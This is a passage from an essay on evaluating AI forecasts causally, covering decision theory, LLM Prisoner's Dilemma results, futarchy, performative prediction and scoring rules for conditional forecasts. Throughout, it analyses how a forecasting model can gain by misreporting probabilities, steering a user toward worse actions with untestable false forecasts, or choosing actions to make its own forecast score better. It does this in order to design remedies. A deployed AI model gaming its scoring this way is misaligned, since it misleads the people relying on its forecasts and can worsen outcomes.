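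The evidential theorist takes one box. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, people who take one box receive $990,000 on average, and people who take both receive $11,000. Taking one box has the higher average payoff whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05 percent of the time. The best argument for taking one box is that people who do so end up much richer than nearly everyone who takes both.

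The causal theorist replies that the money is either already in the box or not. Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more in either case, and a friend who could see inside would always want you to take both. On this view, one-boxers are richer because the predictor put more money in their boxes before they chose. Price (2011) says two-boxers put causal beliefs first, while one-boxers put evidential beliefs first.

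The strongest case for causal decision theory is the smoking lesion, an invented example in which smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) finds that evidential decision theory advises against smoking, although abstaining doesn't prevent cancer, and that causal decision theory does better. Evidential theorists can answer as they did for the database. If the lesion works through a craving and the smoker notices the craving, smoking gives her no new evidence that she has the lesion. This answer is weaker when the common cause affects the choice in ways the person can't notice.

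The operator doesn't need to settle this dispute. Her decision to force or block restarts doesn't depend on the fault, so it isn't evidence about the fault, and under both theories she should compare 0.225 with 0.45. The dispute matters more for how a model interprets "if you act", because the model may treat its own choice as evidence. An evaluator has to test for that separately.

Language models differ here. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each model was told how similar its decisions were to the other player's, from 0 to 100 percent. A causal reasoner should defect at every level because its choice doesn't change the other player's, while an evidential reasoner should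 cooperate once the similarity is high enough.

Six of the nine models went from never cooperating at 0 percent similarity to always cooperating at 100 percent. GPT 5.4 mini always defected, and its stated reason was often that it had no control over the other player. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80 percent similarity, in 70 percent of its answers, and never cooperated above that level. The older GPT-4o cooperated in some answers and defected in others at every level.

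The switch to cooperation looks evidential, and some models used the similarity score in their written reasoning as the probability that the other player would make the same move. This explanation fits less well with two other results: three models also cooperated when the prompt mentioned a similarity score but said it was unavailable, and Gemini and Claude responded even to scores that were pure noise. The percentages are also rough, because each setting had only ten samples.

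More capable models tend to view the evidential theory more favourably. Oesterheld and colleagues first established this trend in 2025, Anthropic found it again when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7, and Kundu and colleagues also mention it. If it continues, evaluators will have more reason to spell out the intervention, though a model's view of Newcomb's problem needn't determine how it reads a question about a database.

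### The dispute over conditional markets

Conditional prediction markets have run into the same problem. In these markets, traders bet on an outcome and get their money back unless some condition occurs. The economist Robin Hanson proposed using such markets to make decisions, an idea he called futarchy. For example, a board could run one market on the company's share price if it fires the chief executive and another on the share price if it keeps him, then choose the option with the higher price.

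In 2025 the blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, objected that these prices are conditional probabilities and don't show what a decision would cause. Suppose traders think that firing Elon Musk would help Tesla slightly, but have heard rumours that the chair of the board hates him and might damage the company to hurt him. If she fires him, the rumours are probably true, so the price conditional on firing would be lower even though firing him would help. The chair's hatred plays the same role as the hidden fault. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* made the same point in 2015, with an example about a presidential election.

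Dynomight also argued that letting the market decide doesn't help. Suppose coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time, while coin B has a 59 percent chance of being a coin that always lands heads and otherwise always lands tails. The coin with the higher price is flipped, its contracts pay a dollar for heads, and buyers of the other coin's contracts get a refund. Coin A is more likely to land heads, but coin B's contracts are worth more if the truth about B may come out before the market closes. Its buyers win if it always lands heads, and if it always lands tails, its price collapses and they get their money back. A user of the prediction site Manifold set up this market, and *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* reports that traders pushed coin B's price to about 90 percent.

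Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepted that such prices are badly biased, but he argued that the bias arises only when new information arrives after traders set the price and the decision depends on that information. He would avoid it by announcing when the decision will be made and letting people with inside information trade. The Manifold article takes a similar view and compares the coin market to gerrymandering, which is a real defect but doesn't discredit elections as such.

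Hanson's diagnosis is convincing, but it is less reassuring for an agent than for a company board. He warns about the sequence in which an evaluator asks for a forecast at the time of the alert, and the agent then reads the logs and decides. His remedy also applies to agents. The evaluator would ask for the forecast after the agent has read the logs and just before it acts.

Both sides also accept randomisation. *No, futarchy doesn't have an EDT flaw* suggests that the decision-maker cancel all bets 99.9 percent of the time and use the prices freely, and in the remaining 0.1 percent choose at random and let the bets stand. Traders then have to estimate what a random choice would lead to, which in the database case gives 0.225 and 0.45. (One commenter doubts that this always matches causal decision theory in Newcomb's problem, where the result depends on whether the predictor can foresee the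 random draw.)

The random draw has to come before the agent's judgement. An earlier post on Hanson's blog, *Decision Selection Bias*, suggests randomly rejecting about 5 percent of the changes that the market would otherwise have adopted. An operator who did this with the agent's restarts would block 50 of the 1,000 in the table. Adding those 50 runs to the runs without a restart would raise the outage rate only from 0.17 to about 0.20. The blocked runs alone would give 0.73, the risk without a restart in runs where the agent chose one, and neither figure matches the 0.45 risk for an arbitrary alert.

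### What counts as not acting

For the coin market with an uncertain closing date, Hanson proposes a separate market before each possible decision, with coin A, coin B and waiting as the options, so waiting has its own consequences. Not restarting the database also has its own consequences, because the agent does something else instead, and other people and programs may respond.

The agent might refuse the task and tell the user, who could then restart the database himself. It might wait a quarter of an hour for more data. It might hand the alert to the engineer on call, or do nothing while a watchdog program performs the restart. Each of these gives a different baseline for the same forced restart, whose risk is 0.225:

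| What happens instead of the agent's restart | Outage risk | Effect of the agent's restart |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody restarts the database | 0.45 | −0.225 |
| The agent refuses, and the user restarts it half the time | 0.34 | −0.11 |
| The agent waits 15 minutes, then restarts it | 0.30 | −0.08 |
| A watchdog program restarts it at once | 0.225 | 0 |
| The engineer takes over and repairs the fault | 0.10 | +0.125 |

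The figure for waiting assumes that the risk is constant from minute to minute, with and without the fault. The figure for the engineer is an assumption about how good she is. The sign changes in the last row because the restart halves the risk compared with leaving the database alone, but more than doubles it compared with calling the engineer.

The engineer may also fail to answer. If she answers with probability r, and otherwise nobody restarts anything, the risk after handing over is 0.10r + 0.45(1 − r). This equals the restart's risk of 0.225 when r is about 0.64, so the restart is safer only if she answers less than about 64 percent of the time. Two models could assign the same probabilities to everything about the database and still give different answers about whether the restart helps, if one puts r above 0.64 and the other puts it below.

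An evaluator should therefore take the baseline from the decision the forecast is meant to inform. If the operator is choosing between letting the agent restart the database and having it page the engineer, the baseline should be what happens if the agent pages the engineer, not what happens if every restart is blocked.

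## Forecasts that change the outcome they describe

So far, nobody in the database case has reacted to the forecast, but in practice people ask for forecasts in order to act on them. An operator who hears that an outage is 60 percent likely will probably restart the database. In the first version of the case, restarting lowers the risk to 10 percent, which makes the forecast look badly wrong. Such a forecast is performative, meaning that publishing it changes the probability of the event it describes.

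### Self-consistent answers

Let f(p) denote the probability of an outage once the model has announced p, or P(Y|do(announce p)). An answer is self-consistent if p = f(p), meaning it is still right after everyone has heard it. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) defines a correct forecast this way. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein et al., 2023) uses the same condition as its standard of honesty.

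Some questions have no self-consistent answer. Suppose the operator forces a restart whenever the forecast is above 0.30 and blocks restarts otherwise. The risk is then 0.10 after any forecast above 0.30 and 0.60 after any other forecast, so no forecast is correct once the operator acts on it.

The sudden switch at 0.30 causes the problem. If f is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one self-consistent answer. For a yes-or-no event, this means that the graph of f must meet the line f(p) = p. If the operator's chance of restarting rose steadily from zero at a forecast of 0.25 to one at 0.35, an answer of about 0.31 would be self-consistent, because she would then restart 58 percent of the time. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) traces this use of the theorem to two 1954 papers, one by Grunberg and Modigliani and one by Simon,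 both written in reply to claims that correct public predictions of social events are impossible.

Other questions have several self-consistent answers. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The probability of a run is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

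A forecast of 0.10, 0.60 or 0.90 makes the actual probability equal to the forecast. The forecast of 0.60 is unstable. Announcing 0.50 leads to a probability of 0.476, and repeatedly changing the forecast to match the resulting probability ends at 0.10. The same process ends at 0.90 if it starts from 0.70. A forecaster that aims only for accuracy could therefore give any of the three forecasts, and its choice largely determines whether the bank survives.

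### One answer, and a better score for a different one

Even with exactly one self-consistent answer, the Brier score may not favour it. Suppose a public status page shows the model's forecast. The higher the number, the more users rush to save their work, and the extra load makes an outage more likely:

f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p

Setting p equal to 0.2 + 0.5p gives p = 0.40, the only self-consistent answer. The expected Brier loss of a report p is

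Expected loss = f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p²

= f(p)(1 − 2p) + p²

= (0.2 + 0.5p)(1 − 2p) + p²

= 0.2 + 0.1p

The terms in p² cancel and leave a straight line, so the best report is zero:

| Report | Outage probability after the report | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

In the earlier proof that the Brier score is proper, the report affected only (p − q)². Here q is f(p), so the report also affects q(1 − q). Reporting zero instead of 0.40 raises (p − q)² from 0 to 0.04 but lowers q(1 − q) from 0.24 to 0.16, because an outage with a probability of 0.20 is easier to predict than one with a probability of 0.40.

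In this example the dishonest report also happens to protect the database. If the outage probability is slightly higher to begin with, so that f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, the expected loss is 0.3 − 0.1p and the best report is 1. The self-consistent report would be 0.60, with an expected loss of 0.24. Reporting that an outage is certain lowers the expected loss to 0.20 but raises the probability of an outage to 0.80.

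The problem is worse in the bank run example, where the forecast with the lowest expected loss under the Brier score is that a run is certain. That forecast has an expected loss of 0.054 and makes the probability of a run about 95 percent. An honest forecast of 0.10 would have kept the probability at 10 percent, but its expected loss is higher, at 0.09.

### How far the best report can be from the truth

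Oesterheld and colleagues call a report performatively optimal if it has the best expected score after accounting for the report's effect on the outcome. They prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases where the only self-consistent report is strictly between 0 and 1 and some other report has a better expected score.

At a self-consistent answer p, the expected Brier loss has slope f′(p)(1 − 2p), where f′(p) is the rate at which the probability responds to the report. For the status page, the slope is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, which is the slope of the line above. The slope is zero only if p is exactly one half or if a small change in the report has no effect on the probability. In every other case, a forecaster can improve its expected score by moving slightly away from the honest answer.

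How much it can gain depends on its influence. Let L be the most that the probability can change per unit of change in the report. For a yes-or-no question under the Brier score, their bound on the gap between the best report and the probability it leads to works out as

|p − f(p)| ≤ L × |p − ½|

The gap is therefore never larger than L/2. For the status page, L is 0.5, so the limit is 0.25 and the actual gap is 0.20. With an influence of 0.1, the gap is at most 0.05, which is a reason not to worry much about forecasts that few people act on.

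Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated questions with five possible outcomes, using 948 randomly generated relationships between report and outcome. The gap, measured as the distance between the two distributions, averaged 0.10. Their simulated forecaster knows exactly how the world will respond and always picks the best-scoring report, so these results measure an incentive, not the behaviour of any existing model.

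For yes-or-no questions, a specially designed scoring rule can make the gap as small as the evaluator likes, if she knows a limit on the forecaster's influence. Their construction uses exponential functions. One rule of this kind has the loss

e^(50p) × (p − y − 0.02)

with y as in the Brier score. It is strictly proper when the forecast has no influence. On the status page, the best report under this rule is 0.42, which leads to a probability of 0.41.

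However, the rule penalizes the same mistake very unevenly. The penalty for overstating a true probability of two thirds is about 4,000 times the penalty for overstating a probability of one half by the same amount. A model trained on such a rule might become much worse at forecasts near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with this kind of guarantee has this drawback, and that no rule can make the gap arbitrarily small when there are three or more outcomes.

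A developer can instead change how the forecaster learns. In repeated retraining, each new forecast is the best fit to the outcomes that followed the previous one, and training treats those outcomes as fixed. On the status page, an initial report of zero leads to an outage rate of 0.20, so the next report is 0.20, and then 0.30, 0.35 and so on towards 0.40. The forecaster ends up honest because training doesn't reward it for changing the outcome. In the bank example, the initial report, rather than the forecaster or the score, determines whether the forecasts settle at 0.10 or 0.90.

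The incentive to misreport arises only if a model's forecasts can influence outcomes and training or selection rewards the model for how its own published forecasts turn out. If a developer trains a model only on questions that were resolved before it answered, its answers can't have changed the outcomes.

### Asking for the outcome given the response

No forecast given to the operator with the fixed threshold could be correct, because the question left out her response. Boeken and colleagues give a similar example in which policy makers impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases is above one half. In this simplified model, distancing always keeps cases low, and without it there are always many. A forecast above one half therefore makes the true probability zero, and any other forecast makes it one.

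The forecaster can solve the problem by giving two conditional forecasts: a probability of 1 that there will be many cases without distancing, and a probability of 0 with it. The policy makers compare the two and choose distancing, and both forecasts are still correct. Climate scientists do something similar when they forecast temperatures separately for several emissions scenarios. In the database case, the forecaster would answer 0.10 if the operator restarts the database and 0.60 if she doesn't, and neither number depends on where she sets her threshold.

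Boeken and colleagues prove when this works. The response has to carry all of the forecast's influence on the outcome, and nothing else may affect both the response and the outcome. The probability of the outcome given the response is then the same whatever the forecast was, so a correct forecast exists and is unique. If the causal structure doesn't guarantee this, some systems with that structure have no correct forecast, although a particular one still may. (They also prove that, even with a correct forecast available, ordinary proper scores generally fail to elicit it.)

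Both conditions can fail in the database example. If a high forecast leads the operator to call an engineer as well as restart the database, the restart accounts for only part of the forecast's effect on the outcome. The evaluator can fix this by including the engineer in the condition and asking about "a restart with no engineer".

The other failure is harder to spot. In the hidden-fault example, suppose the operator also reads the logs. After a high forecast she always restarts, and the outage rate after a restart is 0.225. After a low forecast she restarts mostly when there is a fault, as the agent did, and the rate is 0.365. The probability of an outage given a restart therefore depends on the forecast. Asking about a restart that happens regardless of the logs avoids this, because the answer is 0.225 after any forecast.

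### "Assuming nobody reads this answer"

Conditional questions require the evaluator to list the possible responses. If she wants only one number, she could ask for the probability "assuming nobody reads this answer" or "given that people will read this answer". Suppose the outage risk is 0.20 when the status page shows no forecast and 0.40 when it shows a forecast of 0.40. The correct answer is then 0.20 under the first wording and 0.40 under the second. If the page later shows the 0.20 forecast, the risk rises to 0.30.

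The case for the first wording comes from attempts to build AI that predicts without pursuing goals, such as Scientist AI, which the research organisation LawZero is developing. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier proposal for the system, raises the possibility that even a purely predictive AI could in effect choose which of several self-fulfilling forecasts to give. According to *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a model that ignores how its forecasts affect outcomes risks systematic error, while one that allows for this may have an incentive to change the world so that its forecasts come true.

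The unread wording removes that incentive. If nobody reads the answer, f is constant, so there is exactly one correct answer and the Brier score is proper again. Oesterheld and colleagues note that most earlier work on question-answering AI had the system predict worlds it couldn't influence. An evaluator can ensure that nobody reads the answer during the hour by sealing it until the hour is over and then scoring it.

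Heitzig objects that this wording describes the wrong situation. The assumption is false as soon as somebody reads the answer, and people consult a forecaster because they want the answer to influence them. He is objecting to the simplest version of the counterfactual question. Fornasiere and colleagues propose a different version for training, which asks what the probability would be if the model were to output q, for various values of q. People may well read the answer in those hypothetical cases.

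The objection is convincing when the reader wants to know what will happen. A customer who takes the 0.20 on the status page as the current risk has the wrong number. The objection is weaker when the reader is deciding whether to respond. The operator needs to know that the risk is 0.60 if she does nothing, and the forecast has not failed if she then restarts the database and the risk drops.

For an agent, "nobody reads this" can be false even if no human sees the answer, because the forecast may stay in the text from which the model produces its next command and so affect what it does. Suppose that after writing a forecast p of an outage, the agent restarts the database with probability 0.7 + 0.5p, up to a maximum of 1. The outage risk is then 0.25 − 0.25p for p up to 0.6. The self-consistent forecast is 0.20, which gives a restart rate of 0.8, but a report of 0.25 has a better expected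 Brier score (0.156 against 0.160) even though it overstates the risk. An evaluator can prevent the forecast from affecting the agent's actions by asking for it in a separate session and keeping the answer from the agent.

### Heitzig's set-valued answer

Heitzig keeps the second wording and tries to remove the forecaster's choice among answers. In his example, a founder asks a model how likely her startup is to succeed. Investors will also read the answer, so 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each become true if the model announced it, though 0.8 only precariously. Her question gives the model no basis for choosing among these numbers, so it would be deciding her company's chances on other grounds.

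He proposes that the model report a set of probabilities containing exactly those that could result if readers adopted any part of the set, or none of it, and acted accordingly. The model reports the smallest such set, which exists by the Knaster–Tarski theorem. This rule determines the answer, so the model has no choice in what it reports.

In simple cases the answer is an interval from the probability with no announcement to the self-consistent value that repeated asking would reach. This holds if f is continuous and never decreases, and if announcing a range never causes a reaction outside the range of reactions to its individual values. For the status page, repeated asking goes from 0.20 to 0.30 to 0.35 and approaches 0.40, so the interval is 0.20 to 0.40.

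The method gives an answer for the operator with the fixed threshold, for whom no single number works. If she blocks restarts when she hears nothing, and her only options are to restart or not, the set is 0.10 and 0.60. The conditional forecast contains the same two numbers but also shows which one belongs to the restart, so it is more useful whenever the evaluator can name the response.

The set can also leave out possibilities the reader would care about. In Heitzig's numerical version of the startup example, the chance of success with no announcement is 0.4, and repeated asking from there leads down to 0.1. The smallest set includes 0.1 but neither 0.8 nor 0.9. A variant that includes every self-consistent number gives the range from 0.10 to 0.90, and the founder learns very little from a range that wide. Heitzig leaves open which version is better. He also leaves open how a model should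 learn what would follow from reports it never makes, since outcomes are observed only for the reports it does make.

### Announced forecasts as interventions

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for Scientist AI in which a trained predictor estimates probabilities and a separate program, called the scaffold, decides what to announce. The predictor has to answer questions of the form "what is the probability of Y if the system announces q?", treating the announcement as an intervention.

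The do() matters here for the same reason as with the hidden fault. A predictor that treated its own announcement as evidence could take an announcement of 0.90 as a sign that the database was already in trouble. Under an intervention, the announcement can change the predictor's estimates about the future but not about the past. The event then has a well-defined probability for each hypothetical announcement, and the predictor doesn't need to find a self-consistent announcement. For the status page, it would return 0.2 + 0.5q for each q.

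The scaffold then looks for a q that equals the predictor's estimate once q is announced. Here that q is 0.40. If there are several, it chooses by explicit, auditable criteria, such as which answer is safer. In the bank example, it would announce 0.10. If there is none, it can choose an answer that comes close. For the operator with the fixed threshold, it would announce a number just above 0.30. She would restart the database, and the forecast would still be off by about 0.20.

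Training never rewards the predictor for what happens after an announcement, so the predictor has no direct incentive to steer events. Somebody still has to choose among the self-consistent answers, but that choice is now in code that people can inspect. Heitzig suggests his smallest set as one possible criterion for the scaffold. Both proposals depend on the predictor making accurate estimates for hypothetical announcements, and Fornasiere and colleagues say that ensuring this remains an open problem.

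None of these papers tests whether existing language models allow for the effect of their own forecasts. An evaluator could easily test this with the status page example by giving a model the rule 0.2 + 0.5p, telling it that the risk is 0.20 with nothing posted, and asking what probability the page should show. An answer of 0.40 would fully account for the effect of posting it, while 0.20 would ignore the effect. An answer of 0.30 would account for the effect of posting 0.20, but not for the further effect of posting 0.30 instead. If the model also knows that the evaluator will use the Brier score, an answer of zero would suggest that it is exploiting the score.

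A model could pass this test by solving an equation, even if it doesn't account for such effects unprompted. In a harder version, the evaluator would leave out the rule, describe how users tend to react to warnings, and vary only whether the forecast goes to the status page or into a sealed file. A model that gave the same number in both cases would probably be failing to account for how readers react to its forecast.

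## Scoring two conditional forecasts when only one can be checked

Asking for a separate forecast for each possible response avoids self-defeating forecasts, but it makes scoring harder. Suppose the operator asks for the risk of an outage in the next hour, and the model gives 0.10 if she restarts the database and 0.60 if she doesn't. If she restarts it, she can score the 0.10 against the monitoring log an hour later, but she can't score the 0.60 because it was conditional on no restart.

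When a decision-maker uses a forecast for each of two actions to choose between them, she can later check only the forecast for the action she took. If she scores only that forecast, the forecaster can improve its expected score by using both forecasts to steer her towards the action where it expects to score better.

### A false forecast that nobody tests

Boeken and colleagues show this with an example adapted from a 2010 paper by Othman and Sandholm. A user has two options, say a patch with a 0.5 chance of a good result and a rollback with a 0.25 chance. The forecaster knows these chances and knows that the user will take the option with the higher forecast.

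If the forecaster reports both chances truthfully, the user applies the patch, and the expected Brier loss is 0.25. Suppose it instead understates the patch as 0.20 and reports the true 0.25 for the rollback. The user then chooses the rollback, and the expected loss is

0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875

The lie improves the forecaster's score and halves the user's chance of a good result. Nobody can detect the lie from the record, because the only forecasts anyone can check are those for the rollback, and they are perfectly calibrated.

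As with the status page, the Brier score rewards the forecaster for making the outcome more predictable, even if that outcome is failure. The logarithmic score has the same flaw. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives the example with that score, under which the lie reduces the expected loss from 0.69 to 0.56.

Honest forecasts can still happen to minimize the forecaster's expected loss. In the first version of the database case, restarting is both better and more predictable, with an expected loss of 0.09 against 0.24, so the forecaster has no reason to steer the operator away from it. With the hidden fault, the true risks are 0.4 with a restart and 0.8 without one. If the forecaster has found the fault in the logs and reports these risks honestly, the operator restarts the database and the expected loss is 0.24. If it instead claims that a restart would raise the risk to 0.9, the operator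 leaves the database alone, and the expected loss falls to 0.16 while the outage risk doubles.

A forecaster can also profit from steering the decision when it can correct other forecasters' mistakes. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company that will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever looks more likely to be profitable. The company pays each expert for improving on the previous forecast, which gave solar a 2/3 chance of a profit and wind 2/5. The last expert agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a 1/3 chance. If she reports this honestly, the company invests in wind, where she has improved nothing, and she earns nothing. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, the worse investment, and she earns an expected 1/9 under the Brier score for correcting the solar forecast.

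### Two kinds of correctness

Boeken and colleagues call a set of conditional forecasts observationally correct if it gives the true probability for every action that the user might take after hearing it. They call it counterfactually correct if it gives the true probability for every action that the user certainly won't take. The forecasts themselves affect which actions the user might take. After the lie about the patch, the user certainly chooses the rollback, so the forecasts are observationally correct but counterfactually wrong.

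If the user follows a different decision rule, the forecaster can lower its expected loss by misreporting even the forecast that gets tested. Suppose the user rolls back only if the forecast for the rollback is at least 0.4 and the forecast for the patch is at most 0.4. The forecaster can then report 0.4 for both. The user rolls back, and the expected loss is 0.25 × 0.6² + 0.75 × 0.4² = 0.21. This is lower than the expected loss of 0.25 from honest forecasts, although the reported 0.4 is far from the rollback's true probability of 0.25.

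Boeken and colleagues prove that this problem extends well beyond the Brier score. Their impossibility theorem covers any ordinary scoring rule that can give a wrong forecast of a predictable event a better expected score than a correct forecast of an unpredictable one, and a correct forecast of the predictable event a better score still. Under the Brier score, for example, these three forecasts could have expected losses of 0.21, 0.25 and 0.1875, respectively. No such rule makes correct forecasts the best report for every possible user, even if we only require observational correctness. This holds even when the forecast affects the outcome only through the user's action, and whether the user always responds to the same forecasts in the same way or takes every action with some nonzero probability.

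The proof uses a hypothetical user who takes the predictable action only after hearing one particular wrong forecast for it. The forecaster therefore has to give that wrong forecast to be scored on the action that is easier to predict. The theorem doesn't show that every user is vulnerable to this. A user who takes the option with the highest forecast still gets a correct forecast for that option, though the forecast for the alternative may be false.

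### Choosing the branch at random

One remedy is to give every branch a chance of being tested. Chen and colleagues compare the problem to marking exams when a teaching assistant has time to mark only one question on each. If some questions are more likely to be marked, students will neglect the others. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being marked and dividing the mark by that chance.

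For conditional forecasts, the operator chooses the branch by a random draw with known probabilities and multiplies the Brier loss by 1/P(branch). If she restarts with probability 0.8, the weights are 1.25 for a restart and 5 for no restart. The probability of each branch then cancels out of the expected loss:

0.8 × 1.25 × (loss with a restart) + 0.2 × 5 × (loss without one)

= (loss with a restart) + (loss without one)

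The forecaster can't improve this sum by influencing her choice, because the probability that she chooses each branch no longer appears in it. The forecaster does best by reporting the true probability of the outcome in each branch. With correct forecasts of 0.10 and 0.60, the expected total is 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.33.

The operator pays for this by sometimes leaving alone a database that she expects to fail. She can make that rarer, but the weight on the neglected branch then grows, and the scores become more erratic:

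| Chance of a restart | Weights with and without a restart | Outage risk | Standard deviation of one score | Runs needed for a standard error of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 and 2 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 63 |
| 0.80 | 1.25 and 5 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 124 |
| 0.99 | 1.01 and 100 | 0.105 | 2.58 | about 2,700 |

Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market must give every action some chance of being chosen if honest reports are to score best. If one action had no chance, two experts who disagreed only about that action would expect the same score from any given report. The same report would therefore be best for both, even though it couldn't match both their beliefs. The operator may set the probabilities after hearing the forecasts, as long as every action keeps some chance and the forecaster knows this.

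Hudson doubts that people can do this, because they often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad action at random and may not know the exact probability with which they would take it. In training, very small probabilities also require very large amounts of data. These objections seem strongest where a wrong choice does lasting damage, and weaker for a test database that nobody depends on.

Without the weights, dishonest forecasts can still score better than honest ones even if the user sometimes chooses at random. Suppose the user with the 0.4 thresholds ignores the forecasts in a third of cases and flips a coin instead. Honest forecasts then have an expected loss of 0.240, compared with 0.218 for reporting 0.4 for both options.

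Weighting by the overall frequency of each action also can't make an agent's choices equivalent to random ones. The agent that reads the logs restarts the database after half of all alerts, so this weighting multiplies both branches by 2, and the best reports are still the conditional probabilities, 0.365 and 0.17. Weights based on the chance of a restart given the logs, 0.9 with the fault and 0.1 without it, would change the best reports to 0.225 and 0.45, but the evaluator would have to know those chances.

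*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests avoiding the random draw by scoring forecasts of something observable that stands in for the consequences of the actions. In the database case, this could be whether an engineer later finds signs of a memory leak in the logs from before the alert. The engineer can check those logs whatever the operator did, so the operator can always choose the branch that looks better. However, the operator has to work out the outage risks from the probability of a leak, and the score doesn't measure whether that step is correct.

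### Paying the forecaster by the result

The user can also reward the forecaster for the result instead of for accuracy. If the forecaster gets one point whenever the repair works, it has the same incentive as the user to have the patch applied. Boeken and colleagues call this a utility score. They show that honest forecasts get the best expected score if the user chooses the action that maximizes expected utility according to the forecasts, and the forecasts affect the outcome only through that choice.

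Many dishonest forecasts score equally well, though. Any pair of probabilities that favors the patch has an expected score of 0.5, so the forecaster could report 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 0.5 and 0.25. The user learns which option to take but can't rely on the probabilities. She also has to put a value on every outcome in advance, which Hudson considers difficult in general. He adds that the method can fail if outcomes change what the user values or her ability to report it honestly.

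Boeken and colleagues recover the number for the chosen option by adding a small proper score. The user has to know that the expected utilities of any two options differ by more than some amount. She then scales the proper score so that it can never outweigh that difference. For the patch and the rollback the difference is 0.25, so she could pay the utility minus 0.2 times the Brier loss:

| Forecasts for patch and rollback | Option taken | Expected reward |
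|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.25 | Patch | 0.450 |
| 0.90 and 0.25 | Patch | 0.418 |
| 0.20 and 0.25 | Rollback | 0.213 |

The forecast for the rollback still goes untested when the user chooses the patch. The user also needs to know something about the gap between the two options before she hears the forecasts. Suppose that in the hidden-fault case the disruption from a restart is as bad for the operator as 0.35 of an outage. Restarting is then only slightly better, with an expected loss of 0.75 against 0.80. If she subtracts the full Brier loss, honest forecasts earn −0.99 and steering her away from the restart earns −0.96, so the forecaster scores better by lying. Scaling the Brier loss by 0.04 removes the incentive to lie about the choice, but reporting 0.5 instead of 0.4 for the restart then lowers the forecaster's expected score by only 0.0004.

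### Two forecasters in competition

In Hudson's remedy, two forecasters report on every option, and each one's score is the other's Brier loss minus its own. Steering the user towards a more predictable option reduces both losses by the same amount, so neither forecaster benefits from it. The remedy doesn't require a random draw or a value for every outcome.

The user has to combine the forecasts suitably. In Hudson's main version, the user takes the most favourable forecast for each option and chooses the option that looks best. Suppose both forecasters report 0.20 for the patch when the true probability is 0.50, and the user rolls back. Both are right about the rollback, so both earn zero. But either one could report 0.50 for the patch instead. The user would then apply the patch, and the honest forecaster would earn 0.09 because its rival's forecast was off by 0.30. Overstating doesn't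 work either. If a forecaster puts the rollback at 0.90, the user chooses the rollback and the forecaster loses 0.42 to an honest rival.

Hudson proves that under zero-sum scoring, whenever neither forecaster can gain by changing only its own report (an equilibrium), the user takes the best option and both forecasters give the true probability for that option. He also proves that, among rules that treat all actions, outcomes and forecasters alike, only zero-sum scoring achieves this. A developer is therefore unlikely to create these incentives by accident.

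The incentive is weaker for options that the user doesn't take, since small errors about them aren't penalized. Large errors are risky, because a rival forecaster may overstate the option to get it chosen and then benefit from the first forecaster's mistake. The user can strengthen the incentive by sometimes choosing at random, and here she needs to randomize only among options she finds acceptable.

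The proofs also assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. When one forecaster is wrong about an action, a rival can score higher by steering the user toward that action, as in the energy example. Suppose the patch and the rollback have chances of 0.50 and 0.45, but one forecaster mistakenly puts the rollback at 0.10. If its better-informed rival is honest, the user applies the patch and both score zero. If the rival reports 0.51 for the rollback, the user chooses the rollback, and the rival scores 0.35² − 0.06², or about 0.12.

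Hudson also trained small neural networks on an artificial problem with eight actions and eight outcomes, and let the training reward them for influencing the user's choice. Networks trained on an ordinary score became more accurate about the chosen action, but after an early improvement their accuracy across all actions fell sharply, and the user's results stopped improving. With the zero-sum score, accuracy and results both kept improving. The method still worked when the competing forecasts came from the same network, with random parts switched off so that the forecasts could disagree. It also removed manipulation that a network had already learned, and did so faster than training in which forecasts had no influence. These results are encouraging for cases where forecasters have imperfect information, but the problem is very simple and the experiments involved no language models.

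### Asking an agent about its own choice

In all these cases one party forecasts and another chooses, but a language-model agent may do both. If a developer rewards an agent only for forecasting the result of its own action, the agent can improve its score through its choice of action, without misleading anybody. After finding the hidden fault, it can leave the database alone, forecast an outage with probability 0.8, and get a better expected Brier score than it would by restarting the database.

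Economists face the same difficulty when they pay people for a decision and then for stating a belief about it. In *Non-Distortionary Belief Elicitation*, Pęski and Stewart (2025) give the example of a multiple-choice question followed by "How likely is it that your answer is correct?" Someone unsure which of two answers is right may pick a third that is obviously wrong, then collect the reward for correctly saying that it is wrong. Pęski and Stewart ask which questions an experimenter can reward without changing the person's decision.

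The expected payoff of the chosen action is always such a question. Scale the payoff so that it lies between 0 and 1, let u be its expected value, and let r be the agent's report. The evaluator draws a number x at random between 0 and 1. If r is above x, the agent wins a prize with a probability equal to the payoff it actually achieves, and otherwise with probability x. Its chance of winning is

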